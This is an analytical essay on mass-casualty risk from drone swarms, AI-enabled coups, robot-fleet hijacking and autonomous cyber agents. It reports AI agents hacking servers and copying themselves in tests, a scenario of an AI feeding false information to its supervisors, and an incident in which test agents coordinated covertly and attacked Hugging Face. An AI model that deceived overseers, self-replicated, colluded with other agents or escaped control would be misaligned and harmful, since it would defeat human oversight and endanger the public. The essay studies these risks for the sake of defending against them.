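When the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's is below one, the defender spends less. A richer defender can afford a higher ratio, so one with five times the attacker's budget can keep going at any ratio below five. A defender may also accept a bad ratio for a while, since a $30,000 rocket is cheap if it saves a power station. In 2025 the United States fired billions of dollars' worth of munitions at cheap drones in the Middle East, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*.

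Having to defend many places can cancel out a favorable ratio of defense cost to attack cost. If an attacker can choose among ten cities, and the defender cannot move interceptors between them in time, the defender has to buy ten full sets. With equal budgets, it then needs a ratio below 0.1.

Defenders win a long campaign if they can pay for interceptors and replace them as fast as the attacker replaces drones. In a surprise attack lasting a few hours, prices hardly matter, because defenders can only use the interceptors already in place.

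### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In passages that Mind Matters quotes from his 2017 criticism of the film, Scharre called its picture of helpless victims a "farce" and wrote that "every military technology has a countermeasure". The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that nobody could prevent it.

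Scharre was right that countermeasures existed, but those still in a laboratory can't protect people in a crowded street. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark made a similar point in their reply, excerpted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They doubted that governments or companies could quickly develop cheap defences that covered wide areas. They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to find a defence, they wrote, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, even less than nine months earlier.

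Britain's later experience supports Scharre more. In the summer of 1944, Germany attacked London with V-1 flying bombs, which had no pilots and flew a preset course, much like today's long-range drones. Within about three months, British gunners with better radar and new fuses were shooting down most of the V-1s that came within range. But the V-1s had killed thousands of people before the defenses became this effective.

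Choussat renewed the argument in July 2026 in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. He thinks today's defences work largely because drones depend on human pilots, satellite navigation and radio links. Jamming has been the most important defence in Ukraine, but an autonomous drone would have no communications to jam, a point Weaver made in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). Choussat treats fibre-optic drones as a preview of autonomous ones, because armies already struggle to stop them even with people flying them.

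He also sees problems with the remaining defences. Radar has trouble telling small drones from birds, and people shooting at drones in a city may hit residents. Walls weaken electromagnetic pulses, so pulse weapons work poorly once drones have spread among buildings. Nets cannot cover everything. All these defences must be in place before the attack, which gives the attacker time to study them.

Choussat's argument is convincing about jamming but less so about defence as a whole. He also lists limited range and exposure during flight among the weaknesses of today's drones, and autonomy removes neither. A bullet, net or interceptor can stop an autonomous drone crossing open air as easily as any other drone. Autonomy does prevent defenders from jamming the drone's control link, finding the drone by its radio signals or attacking its pilot.

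### What the interception figures show

Ukraine's General Staff has published separate figures for the drones with jet engines that Russia has increasingly used since late summer 2026. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* give the following rates for long-range drones:

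| Period in 2026 | Slower drones stopped | Jet drones stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% | 87% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% | 83% |

These are one side's claims about its own success, and the November totals include decoys, so they are not fully comparable with October's. Even if the true rates are much lower, they are still far above 1.5%. Russell and his co-authors were too pessimistic about how quickly a country at war could build defences over a wide area.

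Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones to destroy 1,100 attack drones between the beginning of September and early November 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones destroy more than 150 enemy attack UAVs since early November*. But their commander, Yuriy Cherevashenko, said that interceptor drones could not replace anti-aircraft missiles or manned aircraft.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that Ukraine had previously stopped about 95% of ordinary Shahed drones, but stopped only about 60% of the jet-powered Geran-4 over three months. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that crews told the BBC some jet drones are too fast for the interceptor drones. In the last week of the November figures, jet drones made up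 59% of launches but nearly 80% of the drones that got through.

That success was expensive, because a jet engine costs about ten times as much as the piston engine it replaces. Meduza expects defences to make drone strikes far more expensive, though not to defeat drones outright in the near term. The higher price is a serious obstacle to mass killing, since two million drones would cost $200 billion at $100,000 each, compared with $1 billion at $500 each.

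There is less evidence on cheap, short-range drones. Libertad Digital reports that Ukraine stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones (91%) between 29 October and 4 November 2026. That is impressive against drones as cheap as the Molniya, but the figure covers only one week and excludes small FPV quadcopters, which are closer to the drones in the film. The General Staff did not say how many of the drones flew autonomously or which weapons stopped them, so it is unclear how much protection would remain without jamming.

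These rates also don't measure how well defences would perform against a real swarm. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most drones in Ukraine did not cooperate with one another. Cooperating drones could attack from several directions at once and adjust to the defenders' moves, so defenders may do worse against the same number of coordinated drones than they did in Ukraine. Scharre expects warfare to move towards such swarms over the next several decades.

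### When nobody expects the attack

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian bases for long-range bombers with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials later estimated that the drones had hit about 20, damaging half of them beyond repair. Inside Unmanned Systems writes that the attack damaged or destroyed perhaps a third of Russia's nuclear-capable long-range bombers, which is close to Ukraine's claim.

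Russia had years of experience with drones by then, and these were some of its most important bases. But its defences were designed to stop attacks from outside the country, and the drones took off nearby. An ordinary city is likely to be even more exposed than these bases were.

The attack has limits as a model for mass killing, though. Aguirre's smallest example needs about 1,700 times as many drones. President Zelensky said Ukraine took a year and a half to prepare its 117. A much larger shipment would also give customs officers, informants and intelligence agencies many more chances to notice it. And the bombers were large and parked in the open, which made them far easier to hit than people who can run indoors.

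Surprise is harder to achieve after the first attack. In a long campaign, defenders study the wreckage, move their weapons and learn which routes the drones take. Attackers adapt too, as Russia's jet drones show, but they need new equipment to regain the advantage that surprise first gave them.

### Troops, key sites and whole populations

Armed forces can concentrate guns, nets and interceptors within the few square kilometres of a military base, but CNAS concludes that no air defence can provide complete protection at all times. In October 2023, militias in Iraq attacked the American base at al-Asad with two drones, one of which got through and injured several soldiers. CNAS therefore wants armed forces to be able to take some hits and continue their missions. This is a reasonable aim for an army, but when the target is a population, every drone that gets through may kill someone.

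A country also has far more sites to protect than its best defences can cover. Russia said it intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Yet President Zelensky claims that Ukrainian strikes have put more than 55% of Russia's oil-refining capacity out of action. Nobody has independently verified either number, but both could be true, because the few drones that get through can shut down a refinery.

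Homes, schools and markets are even harder to defend. Weaver points out that soldiers can fire bullets and lasers around a convoy in ways that police cannot in a city, where a stray shot may kill a bystander. A city also needs systems cheap enough to install in many places and simple enough for ordinary police to use. Even a successful interception can be dangerous because of falling debris. UNN reports that a woman died in Kyiv when drone fragments fell on two districts.

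If defenders stopped 91% of the 200,000 drones in Aguirre's smallest example, 18,000 would get through. If half of those each killed one person, 9,000 people would die instead of 100,000. But if each interceptor had a 70% chance of stopping a drone, defenders would need 260,000 interceptors within range of the city to stop the other 182,000. Ukraine stopped 4,859 long-range drones in October. No published figures suggest that any city could stop 182,000 small drones in a few hours.

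Most people would have to rely on sheltering indoors. Closed doors, covered windows and basements cost little and protect everyone at once, if people receive a warning and have somewhere to go. Choussat counters that the attack could become a siege, in which drones that remained active in streets and buildings for days or weeks could keep residents from fetching food and ambulances from reaching the injured. Defenders could clear one street at a time, using decoys to draw out drones and nets to protect supply routes. The batteries of a single wave would eventually run out, so the attacker could sustain the siege only by sending more drones while defenders brought in guns and interceptors from elsewhere.

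## How one actor could come to command a robot force

For a human army to keep up such a siege, thousands of people must cooperate, and some may refuse. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the Alpha commando unit did not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

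Refusal is unreliable protection, however. The Chinese leadership replaced Xu, and other units opened fire that June. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with simple weapons. Leaders can organise mass killing without robots, but they have to find thousands of people willing to do it.

A simple model shows why the number of people involved matters:

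chance that an order goes through = pᵏ

Here *k* is the number of people who could each stop the order, and *p* is the chance that any one of them obeys. The table uses an assumed *p* of 90%.

| People who could stop the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

The model overstates how much protection the possibility of refusal provides in a real army, because leaders can replace people who refuse, and soldiers obey more readily when they see others obeying. But if a leader can launch a robot force alone, even this limited protection is gone, because no one else has to carry out the order.

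### Amodei's warning

In March 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a very small group, or even one leader, could in theory control an army of 10 million autonomous drones. According to Business Today, he contrasted such an army with human soldiers, who can refuse unlawful orders.

Zelensky says Ukraine makes ten million drones a year, the same number as in Amodei's army, so an army of that size is realistic. Nobody has shown that one person can direct that many. DroneXL (2026) describes Chinese footage, broadcast that January, of a single soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones. At that ratio, ten million drones would need 50,000 operators. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because of the limits of human cognition. Software that could direct thousands of machines at once would remove the need for many of those levels and for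 their officers, who might object to an order.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI, and a more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. Such a force might defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. His main fear is that too few people would control it. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves.

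Amodei considers whether nuclear weapons or defensive drones could stop a conqueror with powerful AI. He thinks the AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding nuclear submarines or manipulating the people who run the weapons. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment to retaliate. Defenders could build their own drones, but he thinks they would need similarly powerful AI to match the attacker's drones. Even if several powers had such AI, each could still use it against its own people.

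Amodei's argument assumes AI far more capable than the programs in today's drones. It is mostly about conquest and repression, and a ruler who can watch and control everyone has less reason to kill them. His proposals are also hard to combine. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI to resist autocracies, yet he fears that a democratic government could use the same weapons to seize power. He suggests that branches other than the executive should help oversee these weapons.

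### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to take over a state. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could hide a loyalty in a system that appears to serve the public. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and says established democracies are also at risk.

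The plotters might not need an existing army. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) also describes private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to remove the checks on their power.

The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that weapons for wars between great powers have become so expensive that only states with broad support at home could afford enough of them. It warns that if smart weapons become cheap, an unpopular government might be able to arm itself just as well.

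Soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters in the rare year when a leader wants a massacre. Leaders may also refrain from ordering one because they expect soldiers to refuse. Some critics argue that replacing soldiers with drones changes little because soldiers mostly refuse to do things their commanders would not want anyway, and that may be true in most years.

Engineers could also build machines that refuse illegal orders, and these might be more reliable than soldiers because every machine would refuse. But someone has to decide what is illegal during an emergency, and whoever can update the software may be able to remove the restriction. According to Just Security, AI-enabled forces would probably be harder to control than well-trained humans, because complex AI behaves unpredictably and outsiders can hack it. Both problems could ruin a plotter's plans as well as a government's.

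Seizing power takes far less violence than killing a million people, because plotters need to control only a capital, the security forces and perhaps the broadcasters. So the paper supports the claim that one person could gain command of a robot force, but it is much weaker evidence on whether that person would use it for mass killing. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Both measures would give more people a chance to stop an order.

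### Sorting the routes by intention

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories are, in order, nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI systems. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. The paper illustrates each category with a story but doesn't estimate probabilities.

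Categories based on who wants the killing don't explain how that actor gets command of the robots. For example, a government hacker and a lone hacker could seize the same fleet through the same security flaw. Better security would block both, but the threat of retaliation would probably deter only the government.

### A state uses its own force

A state has the easiest route, because it can build the force openly and call it national defence. It would still need a reason to kill on a huge scale, and enough cooperation to prepare the attack. If one worker can fit batteries and warheads to 100 drones a day, preparing two million in ten days takes 2,000 workers. They might not know the target, but some could guess it or warn others. If robots did this work, the state would not need these workers' cooperation.

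Retaliation might deter an attack on another nuclear power. Turchin points out that drones are well suited to anonymous and false-flag attacks, which would weaken deterrence. This is a real problem with a hundred drones but less of one with two million, since only a few countries could build and move so many. A government that attacks its own people has less to fear from retaliation, so the main protection is divided authority at home: courts, a legislature and several commanders who do not all depend on the leader.

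### A small group builds or buys one

Turchin argues that if many terrorist groups bought drones, together they could control enough to kill almost everybody. But the groups would have different enemies, and many would fight one another. A single group would have to buy the whole force itself. Aguirre's hypothetical attack on 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones. At $500 each, with delivery doubling the cost, that comes to $200 million. A rich criminal organisation might be able to pay, but it would also have to obtain an explosive charge for each drone and store the drones without attracting attention. Ukraine's intelligence services took a year and a half to prepare a far smaller drone attack on Russian bombers.

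Smaller attacks are much more likely. DroneXL reports that the Mexican cartel CJNG has deployed drones and used AI tools. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, these weapons could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get (*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, News, 2026).

A robotics company would be better placed than a terrorist group to command a robot force, because it already owns factories. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, companies build self-sufficient robot fleets and end up at war with governments. But most people in the story die from a disease that one company spreads by drone, so even there the robots mainly serve to deliver another weapon. Governments could make this route harder by inspecting large private fleets and preventing companies from obtaining explosives.

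### An outsider takes over a fleet

Instead of building a robot force, an attacker could steal control of one. Turchin mentions self-driving cars, home robots and civilian drones as well as armies. Researchers have since found flaws that exposed whole fleets of commercial robots:

- In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service in a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. They counted about 1,900 machines that had connected to it. Someone with access could see through the cameras and steer the robots.
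- Later that year, they reported a flaw in several newer Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. It could give a person within radio range full control, and one compromised robot could compromise others nearby.
- In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found that he could reach about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners made by DJI, in 24 countries. He had only wanted to steer his own. He could view live video from inside people's homes, and DJI later closed the hole.

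None of these machines carried a weapon, and Aguirre's smallest example requires nearly thirty times as many robots as the largest of these fleets. But the cases show that one mistake by a manufacturer can give a single outsider access to thousands of robots at once. Manufacturers often have similar access because they need it to send updates. A dishonest employee, or a government with power over the company, could abuse that access.

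Ukraine's drones would be much harder to seize together, because many companies make them and crews use different models and radio settings. Fibre-optic drones, and autonomous ones with no receiver, have no radio link to hijack, so an intruder would have to change their software before launch. As armies adopt common software so that different drones can work together, they also make it easier for one intrusion to reach them all.

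Keeping military networks off the internet helps but does not guarantee safety. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, entered an isolated Iranian uranium plant and damaged about a thousand centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. States almost certainly built it, and they had to learn the details of that plant to do so. AI agents that can break into networks might make this work faster, but an attacker who wanted to control many armies' drones at once would still have to repeat it for each system.

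### A faulty order or update

A faulty update or a wrong order can spread through a fleet faster than people can correct it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and took 78 minutes to withdraw it. In January 2018 a worker in Hawaii mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. If either mistake had launched drones with ten minutes of battery life, they would have finished flying before anyone corrected it.

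For a mistake to cause mass killing, though, the drones must already have weapons, full batteries and permission to attack near large numbers of people. Most software faults would make them crash or stay on the ground. States could still build a dangerous stockpile through an arms race, which Turchin compares with the nuclear one. If they fear losing most of their drones to a first strike, they may build far more than they need and keep them ready, so an accidental launch would involve a much larger force.

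Critch and Tsimerman's story about states begins with governments using tens of millions of drones to guard their borders. They write "red lines" into the software, and the drones attack when an opponent crosses one. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. A small violation then sets off a flash war, which spreads until almost everyone is dead. Politicians could reverse the process early, but that would make them look weak. Critch and Tsimerman classify these deaths as intentional even if nobody wanted a world war, because the states meant the drones to kill.

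The scenario becomes less plausible as the war continues, because the machines need upkeep and the people who provide it are dying. The early stages do not have this problem, but a person with time to question an alarm can prevent them. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did this in September 1983, when satellites appeared to detect American missiles and he judged the warning false.

### An AI system turns the force it controls

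An AI system might already command a robot army because a government put it in charge. Turchin argues that turning a standing robot army on everyone would take very little intelligence, and this point matters most in such a case. It is also why he thinks the division between drone catastrophes and catastrophes caused by advanced AI is less clear than people assume. However, his five-line mock program leaves out the difficult steps, because it assumes that the robots can already find people and that the program already has authority over the whole army.

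A more capable AI might obtain that authority without having a body or inventing any weapons. In one scenario, armies supply the robots. An AI adviser proves so useful that a company and then its rivals rely on it, and governments automate their factories and forces to keep up with one another. The AI feeds false information to the officials supervising it, much as Stuxnet's makers deceived the plant's operators. The difficult part in this scenario is automating the economy. Once machines can run it, ordinary drones are enough to kill people.

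The reply does not require exotic technology, but it adds political assumptions. Competing companies and governments must all come to depend on systems that the AI controls, and their independent checks must all fail. Critch and Tsimerman's story also depends heavily on people. An employee who is bribed and threatened hands over a powerful system, and a large minority of humanity then fights on the AI's side.

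Those political assumptions would be easier to satisfy if a leader staged an AI-enabled coup. To remove the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, the leader would have to trust the AI with their work. If it later disobeyed, few people would be left who could stop it. It would be safer to let the AI recommend attacks but allow only people, using separate equipment, to arm and launch weapons. That helps only if those people have time to think and information that does not come from the same AI.

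### What separates today's forces from one commander

Nuclear forces show how states can prevent one person or program from launching every weapon. In an American land-based missile unit, two officers must turn keys together, and a launch normally needs commands from a second control centre. The president can still order an attack without anyone else's agreement, so these rules protect better against a rogue crew or an intruder than against a reckless leader.

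Drones have no comparable system of keys, but today's drone forces depend on people in other ways. Crews carry the drones to the front, fit their warheads and batteries, and usually choose their targets. Units are scattered and keep their own stocks. An intruder who took over headquarters could send false orders, but local officers might question them.

Dividing control of a robot force among separate systems makes accidental launches more frequent but much smaller. Suppose one system commands the whole force and has a 0.1% chance each year of launching it by mistake. If a hundred systems each command a hundredth of the force, with the same independent chance of error, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that at least one part launches. The average number of drones launched by mistake is the same, but the whole force will almost never launch at once. A software update shared by all the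 systems could undo this protection by causing them to fail together.

Armies have military reasons to remove the barriers that keep one person from controlling a whole force. Human approval slows an attack, separate networks make coordination harder, and every crew needs training and protection. These barriers exist partly because automation is limited, so they could weaken as automation advances, even if nobody decides to put one person in charge.

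### Rules on human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. States are negotiating about these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group agreed on possible elements of a new instrument in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a binding protocol.

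The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without that mandate. More than 100 countries wanted a treaty, but decisions require consensus. LB.ua reports that Russia obstructed the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the 128 member states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

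The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Such a ban would make it harder to openly build a force for mass killing, but would not limit how many permitted machines one person may command. DroneXL expected a Western government to propose a maximum number of drones per operator, which would limit this more directly. But a government planning a massacre could ignore the maximum unless inspectors could check its software.

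The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, so the degree of human control depends largely on what officials consider appropriate.

That uncertainty was part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had supplied AI for classified work. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) reported Amodei's refusal in late February. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026), and on 4 March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. No American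 company had received that label before, according to The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei apologised for a leaked memo about the dispute but said he would challenge the decision in court.

Anthropic gave two reasons for excluding autonomous weapons. The first was that it had not built or tested its models for them. *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, a study guide to an interview with Amodei, compares the company to an aircraft maker that tells customers what its planes can safely do. The second reason was Amodei's concern about a few people commanding millions of drones. That concern would remain even if better models resolved the first one.

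Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need, and pointed to the restrictions and safety tests that already applied. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, an interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon said it had agreed to his two restrictions in principle. The disagreement was therefore partly about contract wording and who would decide in doubtful cases.

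A company that refuses to supply a weapon can act as a check, as an officer who refuses an order can, but a government can turn to another supplier. Nonzero supports Anthropic against government pressure but warns against relying on the company's policy to restrain the military. Amodei wants Congress to legislate. Anthropic still included the dispute among the risks it listed for investors in October 2026, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. The outcome will affect the large models that could plan a campaign or coordinate a force, but will have little effect on small programs like the one that guided the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

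## Software agents that copy themselves and attack together

A software swarm needs no factory or explosives, and nobody has to carry it to its targets. Dubber and Lazar therefore think military cyber agents are a likelier road to catastrophe than armed robots. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI can already do nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so building a fully autonomous agent is mostly a matter of joining existing parts together.
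2. States have strong reasons to build such agents and aim them at power, water and fuel systems.
3. Software, unlike a rogue robot, doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition.
4. Once an agent has copied itself to many countries, defenders cannot stop it in any one place.
5. A long attack on infrastructure would do catastrophic harm.

Tests since 2025 have considerably strengthened the case for the first and fourth premises. Dubber and Lazar defend the fifth premise least, and they do not estimate how many people would die.

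### Why a state might build one

Cyberattacks let a government threaten another country's civilians without firing a missile. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. They call this a "cyber dead hand", after Cold War ideas about automatic nuclear retaliation, and expect it to appeal most to small powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also expect an arms race in which states deploy agents before testing them properly, which would make an escape more likely.

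A dead hand only deters enemies who know about it, but a government that proves its agent can break into a power grid also shows the grid's operators what to repair. Dubber and Lazar similarly argue that a treaty against cyber agents would be hard to verify because revealing a software flaw destroys its value as a weapon. An agent that kept finding new flaws would partly avoid this problem, because operators can't repair flaws that haven't been found yet.

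A government also has reason to fear its own weapon. The NotPetya worm, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, started in Ukraine in 2017 and spread around the world, including to the Russian oil company Rosneft. This supports Dubber and Lazar, because it means a state released a program it could not steer. But NotPetya did most of its damage within days, while an agent that survived in the world's networks could threaten its makers for years.

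### What software needs instead of fuel

An AI agent runs on a model, and a capable model needs specialised chips and electricity. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for the cheapest hardware in its tests at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour each, a thousand copies would cost $36,000 a day, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford. A million copies would cost $36 million a day, or about $13 billion a year.

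An agent without an owner would have to earn or steal the money for computing power, or steal the computing power itself. Owners of expensive chips tend to notice when somebody else is using them, because their own work slows down or their bills rise. The swarm also cannot grow beyond the number of suitable computers it can reach.

The third premise is right about ammunition, but software also depends on a supply chain, and attacks on power grids could cut off the swarm's own electricity. Data centres have generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days, and an agent also needs working networks to reach its next target. A worldwide blackout lasting months would therefore shut down most of the swarm. Copies could remain on disks and restart when the power returned, or the swarm could spare the countries that host it, but either would limit the harm.

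### Whether agents can copy themselves

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate abilities that self-replication requires. An agent must obtain a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get computing power, install the model there and keep it running. In one test, the agent must pass the identity checks that financial services require. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, as AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

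AISI still thought these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 shows no newer replication results.

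In 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether AI agents could break into a test server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
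| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts where the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures.

The Claude and GPT agents in the table installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, instead of copying themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights secret. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33% of attempts and is small enough to run on powerful consumer hardware. In one trial, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a computer in Canada. It then copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

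The researchers had made every server easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no security software and the right chips, and the agent knew where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected even moderate monitoring to make the results look much less frightening. So the 81% rate is weak evidence of how often the same agent would succeed against a company that monitors its network. The rise from 6% within nine months is more informative, because the test stayed the same while the models improved.

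### When a population of copies grows

Whether a software swarm spreads or dies out depends on how many new copies each copy makes before defenders remove it:

new copies per copy = attempts per day × success rate × days before removal

The average number of new copies each agent makes works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above one, the swarm grows until it runs out of suitable computers, and if it is below one, the swarm dies out.

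| Attempts per day | Success rate | Time before removal | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 10 days | 14 |
| 24 | 6% | 10 hours | 0.6 |
| 1 | 6% | 10 days | 0.6 |
| 1 | 33% | 10 days | 3.3 |

The first row is close to what Air and colleagues fear. Their agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At that rate, one copy would have nearly 3,000 descendants in the third generation. But the swarm would die out if defenders found each copy within ten hours, or if the agent took a day to find each server worth attacking. Nobody has measured how long that search would take.

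Ordinary intruders, who can be quiet, typically go undetected for ten days. A copied model is harder to hide. The larger Qwen model in the tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps expensive chips busy. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations before anyone noticed. That is a fair answer for one copy, but a growing swarm has to avoid notice at every new site, and after the first discovery defenders elsewhere know what to look for.

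An agent that can copy itself will not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although other researchers have provoked attempts by putting models under pressure. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes research concluding that an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools matter much more than whether it can copy itself. This offers little reassurance about deliberate attacks, because the attacker would supply the goal.

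AI companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model. Both companies relaxed these rules while measured success at replication was rising quickly, though they could argue that other dangerous abilities matter more.

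### Whether agents can break into networks alone

AISI also measures whether agents can carry out a long attack by themselves. It built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step simulations. In December 2025, AISI had reported that models rarely got past the first stages of another simulated network.

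Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck in the improvement from three successes to six. If the improvement was real, a small gain in reliability at each step would explain it. Assuming the steps are equally hard and independent, an agent that completes all 32 steps 30% of the time succeeds at each step about 96% of the time, and one that completes them 60% of the time succeeds at each about 98% of the time. Small gains like this can make long attacks practical quite suddenly. On an attack with 100 steps, the same gain would raise the overall success rate from 2% to 20%.

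The simulated network had no staff trying to expel the intruder. Real attackers have to stay inside while people change passwords, disconnect machines and repair flaws.

Hackers are already using groups of agents against real organisations. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. Its lead agent divided the work among other agents, and together they found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. In another case, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromise some 400 million records. People chose the goal in both cases but left much of the work to software.

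Dubber and Lazar considered independent decision-making the weakest part of an autonomous cyber agent. In 2025 they had examples of agents that did well at individual stages of an attack, but no example of many agents choosing targets and planning the attack without human direction.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI produced such a case by accident. In July 2026 it ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use could not give it access.

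On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same location as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

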